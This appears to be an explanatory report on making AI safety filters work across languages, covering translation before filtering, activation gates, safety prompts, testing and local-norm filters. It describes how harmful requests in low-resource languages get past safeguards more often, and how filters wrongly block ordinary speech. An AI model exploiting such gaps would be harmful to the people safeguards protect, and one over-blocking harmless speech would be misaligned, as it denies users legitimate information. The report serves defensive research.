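AfriqueQwen3.5 9B has one of the better results for low-resource languages, with a score of 90.6. If it missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones at the same rate, that score would be consistent with a recall of about 91% and a false positive rate of about 9%. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would then catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 900 harmless ones. As with other safety tests, the false positive rate could be lower in ordinary use.

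## What else can be done without retraining the model?

A guard model is of little use in a language it handles badly, and training a better one requires examples that may not exist. Without changing the chatbot's weights, an operator can also translate text into English before filtering it, adjust the chatbot's activations as it runs, give it extra instructions, or control how people use it.

### Translating before filtering

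Most filters work best in English, so an operator can translate a Nepali message into English and filter the translation. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a system that does this for 132 languages. A language detector sends English text straight to the filter and everything else to a translator. The translator is mBART-50, which originally translated 49 languages into English. The researchers trained it further to cover the rest. The filter, a guard model with 3 billion weights, writes a short assessment of the English text and labels the text safe or unsafe.

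The system correctly labelled 97.2% of 500 English responses but only 70.4% of their translations into the 132 languages, where random guessing would get 50%. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads these languages directly.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
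| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard's filter scored higher than Llama Guard in English, but its score fell more in other languages, by an average of 19 points compared with 13. Translation is the most likely cause. French has plenty of text on the web, and a filter that scored 97.2% on the English originals should have had little trouble with good translations from French. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. On a standard measure, their translator's output needed more than three corrections for every word of the correct translation. More than one correction per word is possible only if some outputs are longer than the correct translation, so the translator may sometimes have produced repeated text.

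A filter's score on original English text is therefore only an upper bound for this method. Suppose that a share $q$ of harmful messages keep their meaning in translation. The recall of the whole chain is then

$$\text{recall} = q \times c_{\text{intact}} + (1 - q) \times c_{\text{damaged}}$$

where $c_{\text{intact}}$ and $c_{\text{damaged}}$ are the filter's recall on good and bad translations. If it catches 95% of intact messages and 30% of damaged ones, and one translation in five is damaged, the chain catches 82%. Translation can also make a harmless message look harmful, which raises the false positive rate.

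*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation loses or changes meaning most in dialect, in text that mixes languages and in languages with complex word forms. A translation error skewed a Bengali test by turning hot-wiring a car into warming one, and the same error would cause a filter that relies on translation to misjudge the request.

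*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* shows how often translating a response changes whether it is judged harmful. GPT-4o labelled responses in lower-resource languages as harmful or harmless, then labelled English translations of the same responses. The two labels matched for 72.4 to 94.7% of responses. When the researchers added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels matched for only 60.3 to 85.5%. The label can therefore depend on the translation system, though the comparison doesn't show which label was right.

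The best evidence for translation comes from *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of comments that people had written and labelled in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best classifier that read the original text but had not trained on the same kind of comments. When the original-language classifier had trained on such comments, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results favours translation, because there were more combinations to choose from. However, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages with one fixed classifier.

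The advantage of translation grew with the quality of the translator and the amount of web text in the language, so the method may help least where operators most need it. But translating the comments first helped the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B judge them more accurately in six of seven low-resource languages. A model that reads Kannada badly can evidently gain from even an imperfect translation. A stronger model may not benefit from translation. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports that GPT-4o graded responses more accurately without it in preliminary tests.

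A safety-trained chatbot used as the translator may also refuse to translate offensive text, in which case the text never reaches the filter. In the Meta study, training Llama for translation reduced refusals in every language and improved the overall accuracy of translation plus filtering in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with more text available.

The Meta results concern insults and hate speech, so they are only indirect evidence about requests for dangerous help. X-Guard's results are more direct evidence, but they probably understate what is possible today because its translator is based on a model from 2020.

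### Adjusting the model's internal signals

Aziz and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, a model's activations often contain a signal of harm that is too weak to trigger a refusal. Their fix, a few-shot latent gate, strengthens this signal when a request appears harmful.

The gate first measures the request's activations along ten directions derived from high-resource languages. A simple classifier combines the ten measurements into a score, $g(x)$. The researchers trained this classifier on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of ten high-resource languages, plus 32 of each in the target language. They then set a threshold $\tau$ using the same examples. The gate changes the activations $h$ according to the score:

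$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ h - (h \cdot v)\,v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the harmfulness direction, and $\lambda$ is a fixed strength calculated from high-resource requests. In the earlier two-number example, $v$ was (0.6, 0.8) and a request with activations (4, 2) scored 4 along it. If the classifier labels the request harmful and $\lambda$ is 8, the activations become (8.8, 8.4) and the score rises to 12, which makes a refusal more likely. If the classifier labels it harmless, the activations become (1.6, −1.2) and the score drops to 0, which makes a wrongful refusal less likely.

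The table shows refusal rates before and after adding the gate, averaged over Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 49.2% | 69.0% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Amharic | 29.0% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Burmese | 41.5% | 60.9% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Khmer | 50.1% | 74.5% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Sinhala | 49.8% | 76.4% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
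| Yoruba | 43.6% | 70.1% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Average | 43.9% | 67.2% | 9.8% | 12.7% |

The gate closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages, where the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests. An external filter would have to catch 42% of the harmful requests the models answer to have the same effect, and 78% to match the refusal rate in high-resource languages. If 1% of requests were harmful, the gate would cause the models to refuse about 12 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request they refused.

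Results varied widely by model. With the gate, Gemma refused 85.1 to 96.7% of harmful requests, depending on the language, and Llama refused 32.3 to 64.2%. The gate helped Llama only with target-language examples. It widened the gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 to 41.5 points with those examples, but narrowed it to 19.0 points without them. Qwen and Gemma improved even without target-language examples.

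It may be possible to calibrate on examples from another language. A Gemma classifier calibrated on one low-resource language had an average F1 of 0.91 both in that language and in the others. For Llama, the average fell from 0.80 in the calibration language to 0.63 in the others. An operator running Gemma might therefore cover a language without calibrating on examples from it, but would still need some to check that the gate worked.

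The gate increased response time by only 0.7 to 2.2% and left scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test almost unchanged in four of the languages. That test could reveal little damage, though, because the models scored only 23 to 35% to begin with, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

The gate's task was also easy because the harmless requests were everyday instructions. Balani and Panda showed that the signal is much weaker in some languages when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Choosing a new threshold can't separate the two kinds of request if their activations don't differ.

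To use the gate, an operator has to read and change the model's activations. The model's developer can do this, and so can anyone running an open-weight model, but a company that uses a commercial model through its developer's service normally can't.

### Instructions and self-review

Almost any operator can add instructions to a model. The simplest kind, a safety prompt, tells the model to refuse harmful requests. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an English safety prompt on OpenChat 3.5, an older open model. The table gives the number of harmful answers to the same 100 requests in each of five languages.

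| | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 63 | 60 | 76 | 38 | 41 |
| English safety prompt | 7 | 23 | 41 | 25 | 45 |
| Learned prompt | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The model had been less safe in English than in Irish. The English prompt nearly eliminated harmful answers in English but did not reduce them in Irish, which left the model much less safe in Irish. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same prompt raised the average number of harmful answers from 17.4 to 23.0.

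The last row shows a learned prompt, which consists of numbers rather than words. The researchers adjusted these numbers while keeping the model's weights fixed. One training objective was to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. The second was to bring the model's representations of the same request in different languages closer together. Without the second objective, there were 33 harmful answers in Irish instead of 4. The prompt also helped Qwen in two languages not included in the training. Out of 315 requests, harmful answers fell from 36 to 16 in Italian and from 26 to 14 in Arabic.

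In another model, Mistral 7B, the learned prompt lowered the score on a general test of answer quality from 29.6 to 25.2. That test is in English and the safety tests contained only harmful requests, so these results don't show how often the prompt would make a model refuse harmless requests in Irish. Training such a prompt also requires access to the model's internals.

Operators should probably keep their ordinary instructions in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. When the researchers translated the operator's instructions and tool descriptions into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, four commercial models agreed to fetch the page 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more often.

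Another approach is to instruct the model to reason in English and then answer in the user's language, so that its English safety training can apply. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the paper that introduced XSafety, found that this instruction reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English requests by 42% on average.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on translations of 2,000 real prompts that a moderation system had flagged. The models had to reason either in English or in the language of the request. Across seven languages, an average of 7.2% of answers were unsafe with English reasoning and 7.9% with reasoning in the user's language. Nearly all of that difference came from Russian (11.5% with English reasoning, 16.1% with Russian). For requests in Chinese,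 Japanese and Korean, English reasoning was slightly less safe. Larger reasoning models also tend to reason in English by default, so instructing them to do so may change little.

Reasoning in English also raised average accuracy on mathematics problems in Swahili from 25.9% to 57.4%. But on questions about local culture, reasoning in the local language did slightly better in some regions, such as southern Europe.

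Self-review means instructing a model to check for harm before it gives its final answer. Atil and colleagues gave six models such an instruction and tested them on 200 harmful requests in ten languages. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models without and with the instruction.

| Model | English | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
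| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0% | 5.5% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 0% | 4.0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 33.0% → 17.0% | 38.0% → 29.5% | 49.5% → 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% → 11.5% | 45.0% → 30.0% | 54.0% → 59.5% | 50.0% → 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 3.0% | 44.5% → 36.0% | 47.5% → 36.0% |

Self-review worked best in GPT-4o, which was already the safest model. The two smallest models became less safe in English, perhaps because they followed the instruction poorly. The languages that were least safe before self-review generally remained so afterwards. Atil and colleagues left unusable answers out of the unsafe rate, so some of the improvement could come from models giving more unusable answers.

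A model can also judge a request before answering it. The SAGE method of Ding and colleagues does this, relying on models' ability to recognise harmful requests that they would otherwise answer. SAGE reduced usefulness only slightly. Three models lost 1 to 3 percentage points on a general knowledge test, and their average rating for answer quality fell from about 4.6 to 4.4 out of 5. A different prompt, which instructed models to put safety ahead of helpfulness, cut Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge score from 75% to 51%. Ding and colleagues did not break these losses down by language, and a model that already struggles to follow instructions in Amharic may lose more.

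### Testing, monitoring and restrictions

Testing a model in each language before release shows the operator where to use the other measures, though it doesn't make the model safer. It can also be cheap. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) gave five leading models of the time 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the 24 official EU languages, at an estimated cost of $134.54 for using the models. Two of them, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, gave more harmful answers in languages with less text on the web. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes a smaller test in six languages that ran on a laptop in about two hours.

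A small test can miss a real problem. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ requests, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

With 100 requests, $p$ is about 3%. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, an operator would need about 300 requests without a failure. At the average price Kanepajs and colleagues paid, 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in 24 languages would cost about $80 per model.

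Checking the translations and answers would probably cost more. The researchers examined 19 supposedly harmful Latvian requests that models had answered and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. Qualified reviewers can also be hard to find. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check answers in nine of their ten languages but did not manage to recruit one for Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers.

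A useful test records more than the number of harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* ran an automated check on harmless answers from four smaller models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. The check classified only 40.0% as real refusals and another 51.5% as unusable or as excuses about language difficulties. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* recommends reporting results for direct requests separately from results for requests designed to get past safeguards, because the two can move in opposite directions.

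Models that can use tools should be tested on their actions as well as their answers. The ten models in the web page study agreed to fetch the page for 67.4% of harmful requests in languages other than English, compared with 46.9% in English. The increase was not just a greater willingness to use the tool in general. Four commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

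An operator that changes models also has to repeat its tests. Atil and colleagues trained a small filter on responses from Qwen2.5 7B. On responses to plain harmful requests, the filter's F1 was 0.89 for that model but at best 0.68 for the other five models. The results were more consistent on responses to requests designed to get past safeguards, where its best F1 was 0.87 to 0.89 across all six models.

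After release, monitoring can reveal failures that the tests missed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* points out that public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so harm to Yoruba speakers is less likely to appear in them. An operator can look for failures in its own traffic, but it won't find what its filter misses if it reviews only flagged requests. Checking unflagged requests at random is slow. Of the 9,524 requests that the hypothetical filter with 80% recall let through, 20 were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 476 to find one. Letting users report problems in their own language would also help.

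Speakers of a language can also notice kinds of harm that are missing from a test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares such gaps with those in the calibration of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, an automated system can search a fixed list of harms faster than people can, but it is unlikely to discover that the list is incomplete.

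If an operator can't test a language, it can restrict what the model does in that language. For example, it could switch off web access for requests in untested languages while still letting the model answer ordinary questions. In the web page study, this would have stopped models from fetching pages for harmful requests in Igbo, but also for nearly all the harmless ones. Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no case in which a developer had cut off a capability entirely in particular languages, so there is little evidence of how well restrictions work. People who can also write in English could get around them, so they would mainly hurt people who can't.

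### How the four measures compare

| Measure | Access needed | Languages served | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating, then filtering | Messages to and from the model | Any with a good translator | Good for offensive comments, mixed for harmful content |
| Few-shot gate | The model's activations | Six low-resource languages tested, with 64 examples in each | Large gains, but from one study of three small models |
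| Instructions and self-review | The model's instructions, or its internals for a learned prompt | Any the model can follow instructions in | Several studies with inconsistent results |
| Testing, monitoring and restrictions | The service itself, and people who speak the language | Any with available reviewers | Good that testing finds gaps cheaply, little on restrictions |

The gate is most useful to someone running an open-weight model in Khmer or Sinhala, if they can collect the examples and test the result. A company using a commercial model can't install it. Its best first step is to test the model in the languages its customers use, since a strong model may need no further protection in some of them. If the company finds a weakness, it can try an English instruction and a filter that reads translated text, and compare that filter with a capable general model that reads the original.

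None of these studies tested the measures together. Self-review and the gate both depend on how well the model understands the language, so they may fail on the same requests. A translated filter depends on a separate translator and is more likely to fail on different requests, so combining it with either measure would probably work better than combining those two.

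## Can a filter recognise local harms without blocking ordinary speech?

A filter can read a language well and still misjudge text written in it, because some harms depend on where a person is. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai test of filters for a humanitarian chatbot, gives the example of a chatbot telling an asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. That is good advice for most travellers, but it could lead to the arrest or deportation of someone fleeing that government. A filter with a general list of harms would probably let the answer through.

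Filters also flag harmless speech as unsafe. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a request for a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and make a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine. Qwen3Guard in strict mode labelled the request unsafe, although it is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan.

Translating English safety data solves neither problem, because it gives a filter the same situations in another language. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much local knowledge matters. Native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries wrote or checked the test items, and each item also has an English version. The researchers scored filters and general models by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a system ranks more harmful items above harmless ones.

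The filters' average scores on requests were 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English. They scored about 36 points lower on requests for content that encourages people to break a local taboo than on general safety requests. This gap appeared in English as well as in the local languages, so language can't explain most of it. The measure probably explains some of it, because a random ranking's AUPRC equals the share of items counted as harmful, and that share was lower for the taboo requests. Most filters still did well on requests that mentioned local festivals or public figures, as long as the intent was clear.

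### Filters built for one region

Singapore's government technology agency built LionGuard 2 to filter conversations that mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often within one sentence. The team trained it on only 26,207 texts, 78% of them comments from local online forums (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LIONGUARD 2*). They labelled the texts using the three language models that agreed best with six human annotators. In the filter, an existing OpenAI model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a classifier with fewer than a million weights uses those numbers to label the text, so the team can retrain the filter in under two minutes.

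The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set. Singlish is the local variety of English.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 69.1 |
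| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 |

LionGuard 2 also led in Malay and Chinese, but in Tamil it did worse than its predecessor. LionGuard 2 had an advantage over the commercial filters because its developers also built RabakBench and used the same categories of harm for both.

The team's comparison of training data avoids that problem. With the same design, training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and training on both gave 81.5. Adding machine translations in Malay and Tamil to the training data of a version trained on Singlish cut its Tamil score from 50.9 to 23.1. The researchers suspect that the translating model softened toxic comments or missed their context.

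A filter built for one place may not work in another. Of all the systems in the Southeast Asian test, LionGuard 2 had the lowest average score on responses, though the test included languages it doesn't support, such as Thai and Burmese. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the wider region, built using about 870,000 generated examples per language. On taboo requests in the local languages, the filter's largest version scored 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the largest ShieldGemma and 47.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B. In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data raised its general scores but lowered its cultural ones.

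FanarGuard, a filter for Arabic and English, scores each response from 1 to 5 for safety and, separately, for cultural fit. For example, a response that says frog meat is fine to eat is safe, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, identified sensitive topics from answers that users of an Arabic chatbot had flagged. Language models then wrote questions and answers on those topics, and a panel of models scored them. Combined with existing safety data, these made up about 468,000 scored pairs of prompts and responses.

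On general safety tests, the version with 2 billion weights had an average F1 of 84 in English and 82 in Arabic. WildGuard scored 86 in English and 57 in Arabic, Llama Guard 3 scored 81 and 76, and the best PolyGuard model scored 79 and 83. The Arabic tests were translations.

Three annotators scored 1,448 answers for cultural fit. The 4-billion-weight version of the filter differed from their average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. These similar gaps don't show that the filter is as reliable as a person, because an average of three people is a steadier target than an average of two. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, the filter scored 0.54 and the annotators 0.64.

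### Language and setting in Korean

A translated test can't show whether a failure comes from the language or from the local setting. Lee and colleagues separated the two in ROK-FORTRESS, which tests models rather than filters. It has 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety. Of these, 670 mention particular institutions or places, and Korean experts adapted them into four versions: in English or Korean, and set in the United States or South Korea. The researchers scored the harm in each model's answers from 0 to 100 and defined the effect of setting as

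$$\Delta_{\text{setting}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{\text{English, US}} - S_{\text{English, Korea}}) + (S_{\text{Korean, US}} - S_{\text{Korean, Korea}})\big]$$

where $S$ is the average harm score. They measured the effect of language on the other 565 requests, which have no local references.

Averaged over 14 models, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English and about 4 points lower in a Korean setting than in an American one, although the researchers had expected local details to get past safeguards built around Western examples. The requests may partly explain this, because the researchers had refined them against American models and adapting them may have made them less effective. When the requests were reduced to one or two plain sentences, commercial models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, but five open models complied 6.0 points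 more often.

Some of the apparent safety was also general caution, since models refused harmless requests more often in Korean too, in some cases at roughly double the English rate. But caution doesn't explain all of it, because 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean when the researchers left out refusals. Lee and colleagues note that in CAGE, another Korean test, local adaptation made requests more successful. A developer therefore can't assume that a local setting makes every model safer or less safe.

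### The same policy in English and Farsi

An operator might try to handle local harms by giving a filter a written policy. Mozilla.ai tested this with 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered them, and three filters judged each of the 180 answers against English and Farsi versions of the same policy.

Glider, a filter that grades answers on a five-point scale, changed its score by at least two points in 78 cases (43%) when the policy's language changed. FlowJudge, which also uses a five-point scale, changed its score that much in only 3 cases, but it was generally lenient, scoring answers higher than the human annotator did. A filter based on GPT-5-nano switched between pass and fail in about 27 cases (15%). Some of these changes may be random, since the results don't show how often a verdict changed when the filter applied the same policy twice.

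Neither the English policy nor the Farsi one was consistently better. Glider's scores were closer to the annotator's with the English policy. But GPT-5-nano marked 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers as failing under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one, while the annotator failed none. Abdullahi and colleagues found that English policies had a clearer advantage for African languages.

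The filters' explanations were also unreliable. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it. When a user asked about a demand from Croatian authorities to unlock a phone, GPT-5-nano treated the chatbot's privacy advice as help with evading the police. A false alarm like that could deprive an asylum seeker of useful legal information.

### Words and behaviour

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, argues that filters both miss harm and raise false alarms because they react to words, while harm lies in what a message does. For example, an unknown adult might ask a 13-year-old to keep their chats secret from the child's mother. The child's older sibling could send the same words about a surprise present. The message contains no suspicious words, and a filter that reads only the message can't tell the two cases apart.

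A filter can block people's ordinary speech because their language or dialect resembles what it has learned to treat as abuse, and it may also miss real abuse against the same people because its training data lacked examples of that kind. In one study the paper cites, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

The paper tested five open systems in 11 languages. The harmful items were hateful remarks without slurs or swear words. The harmless items resembled hate speech, and some quoted it to condemn it. The table shows results for two of the systems in three languages.

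| Guard and language | Hateful remarks caught | Harmless remarks flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 91.4% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 36.6% | 28.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin script | 22.9% | 19.9% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, English | 99.3% | 60.7% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 84.1% | 69.0% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin script | 60.0% | 56.7% | 0.54 |

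In Hindi, both guards did little better than guessing. On a measure comparable to AUC, native speakers scored 0.99 in English, 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. The guards' results in Arabic and Hindi could equally be due to weak language skills or a reliance on wording. Their shortfall in English is better evidence for the paper's argument, because both guards handle English well.

The test is limited because its remarks are deliberately difficult and both guards were designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. It also doesn't show that a filter aimed at behaviour would do better, since no suitable test sets exist for harms such as grooming and scams. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops such filters.

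### Can a local threshold or policy reduce both errors?

An operator can adjust a filter for each place, most simply by changing its threshold, but a new threshold can't improve how well the filter ranks hateful remarks above harmless ones. In Arabic, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard have the same AUC. PolyGuard catches 47 percentage points more of the hateful remarks, but it also flags 40 points more of the harmless ones. Changing either filter's threshold would involve a similar trade-off.

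Thresholds are more useful when a filter ranks items well. Tasawong and colleagues found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. But the filters often gave borderline items very high or very low scores, so no threshold could pick those items out for human review.

How well a local policy works depends on what the model already knows. When researchers told general models to consider a country's norms, SEA-LION, which was trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, scored 7.3 points higher on taboo requests in local languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.7 points lower and GPT-4o 1.5 points lower.

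Training a filter on local data is the best-supported way to reduce both missed harms and false alarms. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts. The share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, or one of 532. About 69% of the harmful prompts the original model missed were phrased as casual questions, a common style on Taiwanese internet forums. Qwen3Guard's strict mode caught more harmful prompts than its loose mode but raised about three times as many false alarms. Of the strict mode's 21 false alarms, 18 involved politics.

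Even a version trained on 1,078 examples had a recall of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 1.7%. But the test prompts had the same sources and labelling rules as the training data, so the filter may do less well on other Taiwanese text.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Local data reflects the judgements of local people, who often disagree. The Thai annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench, for example, were divided on whether criticism of the royal family was safe. Insulting the family has legal consequences in Thailand, but criticising it is not illegal. Norms can also differ between places that share a language. Chu and colleagues point out that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both.

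FanarGuard's cultural norms cover gender roles, sexuality, religious insult and politics, and Fatehkia and colleagues chose not to model differences between Arabic-speaking communities. If an operator blocked every answer with a low score for cultural fit, people who disagree with the majority could lose access to information that isn't dangerous.

Another option is to take the rules from law. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, and built a filter that can check text against rules the user supplies. Laws are public, and people can challenge them more easily than a company's private policy. But a government can outlaw criticism of itself, and a filter that enforced every local law would then help that government censor its citizens.

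There is a good case for shared standards on help with dangerous activities. Instructions for making a poison are as harmful in Hausa as in English, and a common standard lets researchers compare protection across languages. It can also protect minorities whose own government or neighbours are hostile to them. Harms that outsiders don't recognise, such as the embassy referral, need local rules, and local speakers are best placed to identify false alarms.

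An operator can combine the two by blocking dangerous help everywhere and enforcing norms more cautiously. FanarGuard's separate scores let an operator block unsafe answers without also blocking those that merely fit local norms poorly. Chu and colleagues' annotators similarly marked prompts for blocking only when the risk was clear. They left controversial prompts to the chatbot, which can give a balanced answer, whereas a filter can only block or allow.

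*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends that developers disclose who labelled their data and that platforms send uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language. It also asks developers to publish the rates of both false alarms and missed harms for every language. The false-alarm rate alone can mislead. Of the languages tested, Qwen3Guard 8B had its lowest false-alarm rate on Hindi written in Latin script, but it missed 77% of the hateful remarks in Hindi.
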